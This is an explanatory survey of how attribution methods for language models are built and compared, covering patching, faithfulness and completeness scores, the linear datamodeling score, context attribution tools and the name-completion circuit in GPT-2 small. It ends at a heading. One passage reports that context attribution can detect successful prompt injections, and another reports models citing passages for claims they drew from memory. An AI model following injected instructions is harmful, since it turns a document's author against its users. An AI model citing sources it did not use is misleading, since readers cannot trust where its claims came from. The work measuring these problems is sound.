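# Recent attribution methods for language models and how they are compared

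## What attribution asks of a language model, and what would make an answer right

Attribution methods assign responsibility for a machine learning model's output to the things that helped cause it. For a language model, a neural network that predicts how a text continues, the candidate causes include the words of the prompt, the parts of the network that process them, and the documents used to train it. A method takes one output and gives each candidate a number, called its attribution score. Developers use these scores for tasks such as debugging models and finding mislabelled or poisoned training data.

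One of the most studied examples in the field is the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which appears in this form in a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*. A competent model continues with "Mary". Asking why it does so can mean four different things:

- Which words of the prompt mattered? Presumably the second "John" did, since changing it to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer.
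- Which components of the network mattered? Some part of it has to carry the name "Mary" from the start of the sentence to the end.
- Which features mattered? A feature is a direction or unit inside the network, usually learned, that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept people can name, such as "this name has occurred before".
- Which training documents mattered? The model learned from some body of text that people usually give things to somebody else.

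Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Separate research communities formed around prompts, components and training data. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that these communities nevertheless rely on the same techniques: changing something and watching the output, taking gradients, and fitting a simple linear model to the network's behaviour. The word "feature" can cause confusion, because their paper uses "feature attribution" to mean scoring parts of the input, while researchers who study the insides of language models mostly use "feature" for the learned internal units.

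### The parts of a language model

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an early model used in much of this literature, has 12 layers. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward block. The attention block has several attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to later ones. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer. The MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons.

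Heads and MLP blocks do not overwrite the vectors they receive. They add to them. The result is the residual stream, a running sum at every token position, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) and m(i) are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in layer i, and r(0) is the vector of the token itself. After the last layer the model converts the sum at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and then into probabilities.

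The sum shows what each component added directly, but every later component also takes the running sum as its input. Changing one head in layer 3 therefore changes what dozens of other heads compute, so the head's total effect can differ greatly from its direct contribution.

A gradient is the rate at which one number changes when another changes very slightly. Standard software computes the gradient of an output with respect to every activation (every internal value the network computes on a prompt) in a single backward pass.

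### A score as a prediction about an intervention

Suppose a method gives some attention head a score of 1.2. The number means little until somebody ties it to an experiment. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, the causal effect of an internal object o on an output F is

ΔF = F(with o set to another value) − F(as usual)

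so the score predicts how far the output will move if someone replaces what the head computes. For a training document the equivalent experiment is to train the model again without it. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, defend this standard against the alternatives. Looking at the top-ranked training examples by eye is subjective, and two images can look alike without one having influenced how a model treats the other. Success at a side task such as finding mislabelled data may depend on peculiarities of the task.

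F has to be a single number. For the example sentence, the usual choice is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the task, reports an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 such sentences. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them, but its average probability was only 49% because many other continuations are possible.

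*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives two reasons for preferring the logit difference to the probability. Components that promote names in general raise both logits, so their effect cancels out in the difference. The logit difference also suits a model whose components add fixed amounts to a running sum. Adding 2 to one logit always changes the difference by 2, but it can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. However, if the model gives the wrong name a much higher logit, any crude damage to the network lowers that logit and looks like an improvement, so it is worth checking the two logits separately.

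### Changed to what?

The equation above does not specify which "other value" to use, and much of the disagreement between methods starts with that choice. One option is to take the value from a counterfactual prompt, a version of the sentence changed in one controlled respect. Activation patching does this by running the model on both prompts, copying one internal activation from one run into the other, and measuring the change in output. The result depends on how the two prompts differ. The following variants adapt a list by Heimersheim and Nanda to the example sentence.

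| Counterfactual prompt | What patching then locates |
|---|---|
| When **Alice** and John went to the store, John gave an apple to | Where the model represents the name itself |
| When Mary and John went to the store, **Mary** gave an apple to | The identity and the position of the recipient |
| When **John** and **Mary** went to the store, **Mary** gave an apple to | The identity of the recipient, with the position fixed |
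| When **Alice** and **Bob** went to the store, **Charlie** gave an apple to | All components relevant to the task |

Patching between two prompts misses components that behave the same way on both. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find the components that distinguish the two politicians but not those that determine that the answer should be a country.

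The direction of copying also matters. Copying counterfactual activations into the original run tests whether a component is necessary, while copying original activations into the counterfactual run tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, disabling one has no effect, but restoring one brings the answer back. If both heads are needed, disabling one removes the answer, and restoring only one does not bring it back.

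Ablation means removing a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a component's average output as a constant offset. Mean ablation substitutes the average over a reference set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across that set and keeps whatever is constant. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice. Substituting the activation from a counterfactual prompt removes only the difference between the two prompts.

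*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows how much this choice matters. It examines a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". The only information the program uses from one of the transformer's connections is the tokens' positions. Positions are the same for every input, so the connection seems irrelevant when its value is replaced with a counterfactual one, but essential when it is set to zero, which destroys the information. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation answer as the truth and concluded that three automatic search methods fell short. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score connections and matched the answer key to the ablation the methods used. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. Similarly, zero ablation on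 the name task tests for everything involved, including the parts of the model that decide a name should come next, whereas mean ablation tests only for the parts that pick the right name, with that decision taken as given.

### Faithfulness and circuit completeness

Scores for single components are often a step towards a circuit, a small subgraph of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. (Wang and colleagues found one of 26 attention heads for the name task.) The standard test of a circuit is faithfulness: ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour is left. With m standing for the logit difference,

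f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where the empty circuit is the model with all components ablated. If the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the empty circuit 0 and the circuit 3.4, then f = 3.4 / 4.0 = 0.85. If the empty circuit had scored 1.0, the same circuit would get only 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.80, because it would owe part of its 3.4 to the baseline. Mueller and colleagues measure f at many circuit sizes and condense the results into two summary scores, CPR and CMD.

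Even with the formula fixed, the reported value depends on how the circuit is ablated and how the results are averaged. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues retested it by ablating connections instead of whole heads, the median rose well above 100%. Suppose the full model scores 4 and 1 on two prompts, and a circuit scores 3 and 1.5. Averaging the scores first gives 4.5 / 5, or 90%. Computing each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 150%, which average to about 113%. Miller and colleagues found the same upward shift in the real data. They also found a wide spread between prompts, so a circuit can have a good average even if it scores too high on some prompts and too low on others.

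Faithfulness also has a blind spot, which Wang and colleagues illustrate with a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them. Either circuit alone is perfectly faithful, yet an account that names just one has missed half of the mechanism. Circuit completeness catches this by ablating the circuit itself and leaving the rest of the network intact:

c = (m(everything outside the circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

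The best value of c here is 0. If removing the circuit in the example leaves a logit difference of 0.2, then c = 0.05 and little of the behaviour comes from outside the circuit. If it leaves 3.0, then c = 0.75 and a good part of the explanation is missing.

### The linear datamodeling score

Attribution to training documents needs a different test, because nobody can switch off a document in a trained model. Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), now the standard test. Researchers draw random, equal-sized subsets of the training data and train a new model on each. The attribution method predicts each new model's output by adding up the scores it gave the documents in that model's subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over many test prompts.

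In a small invented example, six documents, A to F, have scores of 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1, 0.0 and −0.3 for the answer "Mary". The scores add up to 1.8. Five new models are trained, each on the four documents left after two are removed at random.

| Removed | Sum of remaining scores | Predicted rank | Logit difference after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.2 | 1 | 2.9 | 2 |
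| A, E | 0.8 | 2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| B, D | 1.1 | 3 | 3.3 | 3 |
| C, F | 1.7 | 4 | 3.6 | 5 |
| D, F | 2.0 | 5 | 3.5 | 4 |

Four of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences sum to 4. Spearman's formula then gives 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8. The sums are far from the real logit differences, but this doesn't lower the method's score because only the order counts. One can also compute the same correlation by removing random sets of sentences from a prompt instead of documents.

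Five removals are far too few in practice. Park and colleagues recommend training 100 to 500 models, which is practical only when the models are small. Training is also random, so two models trained on identical data differ, and this noise pulls the measured correlation towards zero. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) show in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* that with R retrainings per subset, an ordinary (Pearson) correlation is divided by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the ratio of training noise to the real differences between subsets. They estimate λ at 0.39 for GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text and 3.43 for a small image classifier. With the common choice of five retrainings, a true correlation of 0.50 would be measured as about 0.48 in the GPT-2 experiment and 0.39 in the image one. The reduction applies to every method tested against the same retrained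 models, so it distorts comparisons between experiments more than rankings within one.

A more serious limit of the LDS is that it adds up individual scores. If two documents state the same fact, removing either one may change nothing while removing both erases the fact, and adding two individual scores cannot capture that. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) includes a task with twelve groups of training data in which a predictor that allows for interactions reached a rank correlation of 0.164 with the retrained models. Summing individual scores from the same predictor gave 0.031. Both correlations are low, but a method that accounts for interactions gets no credit for doing so under the LDS.

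### Recovering an answer known in advance

Instead of intervening, researchers can set up a test whose right answer they already know. For circuits, this means building a model around a known mechanism, like the compiled transformer above. For training data, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, introduced the task of fact tracing. They trained an existing model further on facts it did not know, then tested whether attribution methods could find the documents it had learned them from. With real facts, the list of correct documents may be incomplete, since a model could infer that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that mentions only Honolulu. Akyürek and colleagues therefore added a dataset about made-up entities, where such inferences are impossible.

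Tests of this kind use measures borrowed from search engines. Precision is the share of the items a method returns that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct items that it returns. If a known circuit has 8 connections and a method names 10, of which 6 are right, its precision is 0.60 and its recall is 0.75. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Recall@N. When N documents taught a fact, Recall@N is the fraction of them that the method ranks in its top N. If five documents taught the fact and three of them are in the top five, Recall@5 is 0.6. Precision and recall are equal here because the number of documents counted as returned is the same as the number of correct ones.

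These measures take little compute and avoid the noise of retraining, but they test something slightly different from a causal effect. When fifty documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may have little effect, yet Recall@50 still counts each as a correct answer. A search formula such as BM25, which ranks documents by weighted word overlap without using the model, can do very well on such a test.

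### Estimating interventions with gradients

Running every intervention is expensive. A model with thousands of components needs thousands of patched runs per prompt, and retraining once per document is out of the question. Most fast methods therefore replace the experiment with a first-order approximation:

change in F ≈ gradient of F with respect to o × change in o

Suppose an activation is 2.0 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the counterfactual one, and the gradient of the logit difference at the original value is 0.8. The estimated effect of patching is 0.8 × (0.5 − 2.0) = −1.2. One backward pass computes the gradients for all components. Influence functions apply the same idea to training data, estimating how the output would change if one example had slightly more or less weight. Park and colleagues point out that such a first-order approximation assumes the effects of individual examples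 are additive, as does the LDS.

The approximation is reliable for small changes, but swapping in an activation from another prompt is often a large change. For example, an output might rise one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stay flat. If the original activation is 3 and the counterfactual is 0, patching lowers the output by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero and the component looks irrelevant.

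Integrated gradients repair this by averaging the gradient along the straight line between the two values:

score = (original value − counterfactual value) × average gradient along the way

In the example, the gradient is 1 for a third of the distance and 0 for the rest, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is the correct size. In practice, methods sample only a few points along the line. With ten evenly spaced points (0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 3), three fall where the gradient is 1, so the average gradient is 0.3 and the estimate is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. This takes ten backward passes instead of one.

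When all the inputs to a calculation move along the line together, their integrated gradients add up exactly to the total change in output. This property is often called completeness, but the word has other meanings in this literature. Arora and colleagues use it both for the ablation ratio c defined above and for a rule that the total attribution should stay the same from layer to layer. Wang and colleagues use it for a stricter requirement, that the circuit and the full model should remain similar whichever part of the circuit is removed from both. The graph completeness score, used for attribution graphs, measures how much of the input to a graph's nodes comes from features and tokens rather than reconstruction error. A high graph completeness score is good, whereas the best value for circuit completeness is 0.

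## Attributing an answer to parts of the prompt

People often give a language model a text, such as a news article or a set of search results, and ask a question about it. The text is called the context, and context attribution means finding which parts of it led the model to its answer. Experiments take much less computation here than with training data, since anyone can delete a sentence and run the model again. But deleting one sentence at a time requires one run per sentence, and it misses any fact that the context states twice.

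Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many sentences at once, at random. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Keep each sentence with probability 1/2 and delete the rest.
3. Run the model on what remains and record the probability p of the original answer. The model does not write a new answer.
4. Convert p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better.
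5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 32 times, then fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the sentences present. The weight of each sentence is its attribution score.

The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises the total size of the weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. This works because a typical statement depends on only a few sentences. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences, so 32 runs can be enough for a context of 98 sentences when only a few of them matter.

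### A worked example

Suppose the context has three sentences: A, "The museum closes at 6 p.m."; B, "On Fridays it stays open three hours longer"; and C, "Children get in free". A user asks when the museum closes on Fridays, and the model answers "9 p.m." Three sentences have only eight subsets, so this invented example can include every subset.

| Sentences kept | Probability of "9 p.m." | Log-odds |
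|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| A, B | 0.91 | 2.31 |
| A, C | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| B, C | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| A | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| B | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| C | 0.02 | −3.89 |
| None | 0.02 | −3.89 |

When each subset of the sentences appears once, a sentence's weight without the penalty is the average log-odds with the sentence minus the average without it. The weights are 2.70 for A, 3.45 for B and −0.03 for C. At the strength used in ContextCite, the penalty moves each weight towards zero by up to 0.04, leaving 2.66, 3.41 and 0.

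Deleting A alone from the full context lowers the log-odds by 4.39, well over its score of 2.66. The score is lower because it also averages over subsets without B, where A helps little. Repeated facts also get low scores. If five sentences state the same fact, each one matters only in the 1/16 of subsets that lack the other four, so each gets about 1/16 of the effect of deleting all five, and together they get less than a third of it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail in such cases and suggest checking it against a few deletions not used to fit it. Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. Without "Charlie lives in New York", the "He" in the next sentence may refer to somebody else.

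### Replacing deletions with attention weights

ContextCite needs 32 or more forward passes for each answer, and its fitted weights can't be reused for the next one. Attention weights could be used instead without extra forward passes. Whenever the model produces a token, each attention head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much information it takes from each. Averaging these weights over all heads gives a score for every sentence. In the ContextCite experiments, this average came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

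The average is unreliable because heads have different functions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives the example of a question about a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report. One head in Phi-3.5-mini attended to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words. Attention also affects the probabilities of all possible next words, not just the one the model produces. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its heads will probably attend to evidence for both.

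Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head:

score of a sentence = sum over heads of (coefficient of the head × its attention to the sentence)

Suppose one head gives sentence A a weight of 0.6 and sentence B a weight of 0.1, while a second gives A 0.1 and B 0.7. B has the higher plain average, 0.40 against 0.35. If the learned coefficients are 2 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, A scores 1.21 and B scores 0.27.

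To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry took 2,000 training examples, made 32 random deletions in each, and adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted the effects of the deletions as well as possible. This takes about 64,000 forward passes, once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even when the software has to recompute the attention weights. ContextCite uses 32 passes per answer, so AT2 requires less total computation after about 2,000 answers.

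Measuring the effects of deletion may also come to require fewer model calls. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that the effect of deleting each token separately can be estimated with a number of model calls that depends on the acceptable error and not on the length of the prompt. The proof assumes that the output responds smoothly enough when tokens are only partly suppressed. Their measurements on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, were consistent with this.

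### Removal tests and their bias

ContextCite and AT2 were both built to predict the effect of deleting parts of the context, and both were tested on such deletions with two measures. The top-k drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability after the k highest-scored parts of the context are removed. The LDS is used here with random subsets of the context instead of the training data.

The ContextCite test used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA (questions about a Wikipedia article), HotpotQA (questions that combine several documents) and CNN DailyMail (news summaries). With only 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat average attention, gradient size, text similarity and deleting one sentence at a time, on both Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. The AT2 test used 400 examples per dataset, with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Even with coefficients learned from a general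 instruction dataset, AT2 beat average attention and gradients and performed about as well as ContextCite's procedure with many deletions.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared ContextCite with three other methods. AttriBoT approximates deleting each part in turn, TracLLM searches long contexts with similar deletions, and TokenShapley works from the model's internal representations. These are their results on HotpotQA:

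| Method | Top-1 drop, Llama 3 8B | LDS, Llama 3 8B | Top-1 drop, Qwen3-8B | LDS, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 41.66 | 0.87 | 45.20 | 0.87 |
| AttriBoT | 23.29 | 0.76 | 92.24 | 0.85 |
| TracLLM | 22.32 | 0.71 | 88.65 | 0.81 |
| TokenShapley | 0.88 | 0.12 | 3.47 | 0.12 |

ContextCite had the highest LDS in every test across three models and three datasets. AttriBoT had the largest top-1 drop in all six tests on Qwen models. Trinh and colleagues point out that this is partly because each metric measures what the winning method is designed to predict. ContextCite is fitted to predict the effects of random deletions, and the LDS measures how well scores do this. AttriBoT estimates the effect of a single deletion, which is what the top-1 drop measures.

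They therefore added a test based on correct answers to multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, each with six passages of context. TracLLM did best in seven of nine settings. On Qwen3-32B, TracLLM's top passage alone recovered 86% of the accuracy gain from the full context, compared with 57% for ContextCite's top passage. Removing TracLLM's top passage lost only 25% of the gain, presumably because the remaining passages could make up for it.

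*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes another bias, which affects tests that use a token's score as the probability of keeping it. A method that assigns larger scores leaves more of the prompt intact and can look better for that reason alone. The paper proposes rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of information.

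### Gradients, relevance propagation and long answers

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tests seven methods on Qwen3-8B with 1,243 examples from 13 tasks, including retrieval among distractors, mathematics and questions that combine several facts. Each method attributes the model's full response, including its reasoning, to parts of the prompt. The main measure, RISE, deletes the prompt bit by bit, from highest score to lowest, and tracks the probability of the response. If a method ranks the important parts first, the probability falls quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better.

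The averages in this table give each of the 13 tasks equal weight.

| Method | HotpotQA | MATH | Retrieval with eight queries | Average of 13 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaTrace | 0.028 | 0.232 | 0.429 | 0.128 |
| FlashTrace | 0.033 | 0.349 | 0.352 | 0.144 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.075 | 0.354 | 0.371 | 0.155 |
| AttnLRP | 0.155 | 0.368 | 0.377 | 0.277 |
| Context Length Probing | 0.101 | 0.362 | 0.510 | 0.301 |
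| Perturbation | 0.133 | 0.380 | 0.499 | 0.302 |
| ReAGent | 0.145 | 0.388 | 0.487 | 0.326 |

DeltaTrace had the lowest score on ten tasks. FlashTrace, which follows the influence of the prompt through a long response, did best on the three retrieval tasks that involve looking up several keys (labels with values attached) at once. DeltaTrace did best on the three that involve finding several values of a single key. AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation, starts from the output and passes a score backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each step. It came fourth on average, far behind the top three.

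DeltaTrace also works backwards, but it uses two runs, one with the original prompt and one with the chosen tokens blanked out. It uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs instead of the gradient at one point. Like integrated gradients, it therefore detects an effect even where the output has levelled off and the gradient is zero. The token scores add up to the measured change in the log-probability of the response. The comparison using RISE may also favour the method closest to the test, because DeltaTrace divides up the effect of blanking out tokens and RISE removes tokens. The comparison leaves out ContextCite, AT2 and plain gradients.

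*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) includes a plain gradient method in a smaller test on 60 cases where a model had failed. With the ranking from AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation, changing 1.7 tokens was enough on average, and the method succeeded in every case. The gradient method needed 3.7 tokens and succeeded in 96.7% of cases. CP-LRP, another form of relevance propagation, needed 2.0 tokens, so the choice between the two forms mattered much less than using relevance propagation instead of gradients.

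Long answers are harder to attribute because the model also conditions on what it has already written. Suppose it writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite may find no source for the second sentence, since the birth year is now in the answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents CAGE, which traces influence from the prompt through the generated sentences to the final answer. Combined with five existing attribution methods, CAGE beat direct attribution in all 40 sentence-deletion tests, by 11% on average.

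### Causing an answer and supporting it

All of these methods look for the parts of the prompt that caused the answer, whereas a citation usually means that the source supports the statement. A sentence in the prompt can support an answer without having caused it, and the reverse is also possible.

Text in a prompt can cause a wrong answer without supporting it. This happens when a model misreads a sentence or follows a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in a document. A search for supporting evidence could easily miss the injected text. In one test, 91 prompt injections succeeded against Llama-3-8B, and ContextCite gave the injected text the highest score in 90 of them.

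The reverse happens when the model has already learned the fact. ContextCite's top score for the statement that the Australian politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party was only 0.04, although the article links Askin with the Liberals. The model may have learned this in training, or the article may state it more than once, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone. Trinh and colleagues tested the effect of prior knowledge by training models further on some of the passages that later appeared in the prompts. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted downwards after this training, but the best attempt to identify the learned passages from the scores was only 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

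Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models cite a passage for something they answered from memory. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked again. A model that repeated the original value must have relied on memory. The smallest Qwen2.5 model did this for 1.2% of the usable claims, the largest one tested for 13.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B for 15.7%. The four models above 1.5 billion parameters still cited a passage for between 89% and 100% of their claims from memory.

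The rates depend on the replacement. For Qwen2.5-7B, moving dates by 2 to 5 years gave a rate of 4.6%, and moving them by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%, perhaps because the more distant dates were less plausible. The swap also creates a conflict that the original prompt did not contain. The experiment therefore shows whether the answer follows memory or the passage when the two disagree, but not which of them produced the answer when they agree.

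Abbas and colleagues tested whether attribution methods can distinguish claims that a model drew from memory from claims it drew from the passages. They measured how often a method ranks one claim of each kind in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5. The standard automatic check of whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance on any of the six models. Removing one passage at a time did only slightly better, scoring between 0.54 and 0.67. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the whole context, at the exact token in dispute, scored 0.79 on average. This was still too inaccurate to act on, because the comparison reflects what the model knew rather than whether it used that knowledge.

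## Path patching and the circuit for completing a name

Deleting or changing words in a prompt shows which ones matter, but not how the model uses them. For example, the model has to use the second "John" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" to arrive at the answer "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this process through the attention heads of GPT-2 small. They named the task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence. They also introduced path patching, which later methods for finding circuits build on.

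### What activation patching leaves open

After activation patching changes one head's output, the rest of the model runs as usual. Suppose patching head A lowers the logit difference by 2.5. Head A might write "Mary" directly into the residual stream, or it might write a signal that "John" has occurred twice that affects where a later head B attends. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) points out that activation patching cannot distinguish these cases.

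In the terminology of *The Hydra Effect* (2023), the 2.5 is a total effect because it includes all the resulting changes in later components. A direct effect is the change in output when every other component keeps its original value.

### Path patching step by step

Path patching measures how one component, the sender, affects the output through another, the receiver. The receiver can be the final residual stream, from which the model computes the logits, or an input to a later attention head. Each head has query, key and value inputs. It compares a query from the current position with keys from this and earlier positions to determine where to attend, then collects values from those positions.

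A suitable counterfactual prompt here is the version with three unrelated names (Alice, Bob and Charlie), which has no right answer. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and store the outputs again.
3. Run the original prompt with the sender's output replaced by its counterfactual value. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, but let the MLP blocks recompute. Record the value that the receiver would now have.
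4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver, which gets the recorded value. Everything after the receiver recomputes as usual.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the unmodified model, and average the change over many pairs of prompts. Wang and colleagues used more than 200.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 blocks every route from the sender to the receiver that goes through another head. A "direct" path in this sense can still pass through MLP blocks.

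In the invented example, path patching from head A to the logits might lower the logit difference by only 0.1, while path patching from head A to head B's query lowers it by 2.4. Head A would then matter almost entirely because it influences where head B attends. (The two numbers add up to 2.5 here, but in a real network they need not.)

### The circuit Wang and colleagues found

The search started at the logits and worked backwards. It first tested each of the 144 heads as sender at the last position of the sentence, with the logits as receiver. Only a few heads had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer, counted from zero) greatly reduced the logit difference, so these heads favour the right name. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it.

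Wang and colleagues then found that the three helpful heads put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. To check that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended only to a single name. That name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name movers, made their queries the next receivers, and repeated the search until they reached the early layers.

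| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and mark the name as repeated |
| Induction heads | 4 | Also detect the repetition, using what the previous token heads recorded |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Pass this on to the last position and turn the name movers away from "John" |
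| Name movers | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

Together the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, but mostly the position. Wang and colleagues measured the two effects separately by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Reversing only the information about the name reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, while reversing only the position reduced it to −0.99. With both reversed it was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

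The circuit has 26 attention heads, each used only at particular positions, so it includes just 1.1% of all head-position pairs. It describes only the attention heads' part of the computation, and Wang and colleagues left all the MLP blocks in place when they measured its faithfulness at 87%. GPT-2 small could still do the task after losing any one MLP block other than the first, but not after losing all the later ones together.

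The account correctly predicted that if the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names would confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that somebody could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found further support in *Beyond Patching*, using a method that needs no counterfactual prompts. They ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by analysing gradients across paraphrases of the same prompt, and their top ten all belonged to the known circuit.

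### Backup heads

Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, even though these heads write the answer. When Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching with the three heads removed, some heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. The negative name movers also lowered the logit difference less than before, and one of them, 10.7, even began to raise it. The cause is unclear, but Wang and colleagues suspect dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

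The name movers have the largest direct effect in the intact model, but someone who ran only the ablation would conclude that they hardly matter. The 5% figure correctly measures the effect of removing them, but removing them also changes how the other heads behave.

Backup heads also make it hard to tell whether a circuit is complete. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head version fell 0.46 short. But when a whole group of heads, such as the name movers, was removed from both the small circuit and the full model, the full model did far better because it still had its backup heads. The 26-head circuit passed this test and another that removed random sets of heads. It failed when a search picked out the most damaging sets to remove, with a difference of up to 3.09 between circuit and model. Those sets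 mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

### Testing any set of paths

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method from a sender and its receivers to any set of paths from input to output. A researcher picks the paths they think matter, feeds the original prompt to those and the counterfactual prompt to all others, and checks whether the output stays the same.

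The difficulty is that paths share components. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues solve this by giving each path its own copy of the input. In a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum, the output is

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times because there are four paths. With a separate label for each copy, this becomes

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

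Replacing x₃ alone changes the path through both layers and leaves the other three paths as they were.

The score is the proportion explained. If feeding the counterfactual prompt to every path changes the output by 0.50 on average, and feeding it only to the supposedly unimportant paths changes it by 0.10, the chosen paths explain 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 80%.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test a well-known account of how two attention heads cooperate to continue repeated text, for example completing "N" as "Nathan" when that name appeared earlier. In a small two-layer model, the simplest version of the account explained only 28.2% of the effect. Adding paths over several rounds raised this to 73.5%. A high score, like high faithfulness, means that the chosen paths are sufficient, but not that the list is complete.

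### Automating the search with ACDC

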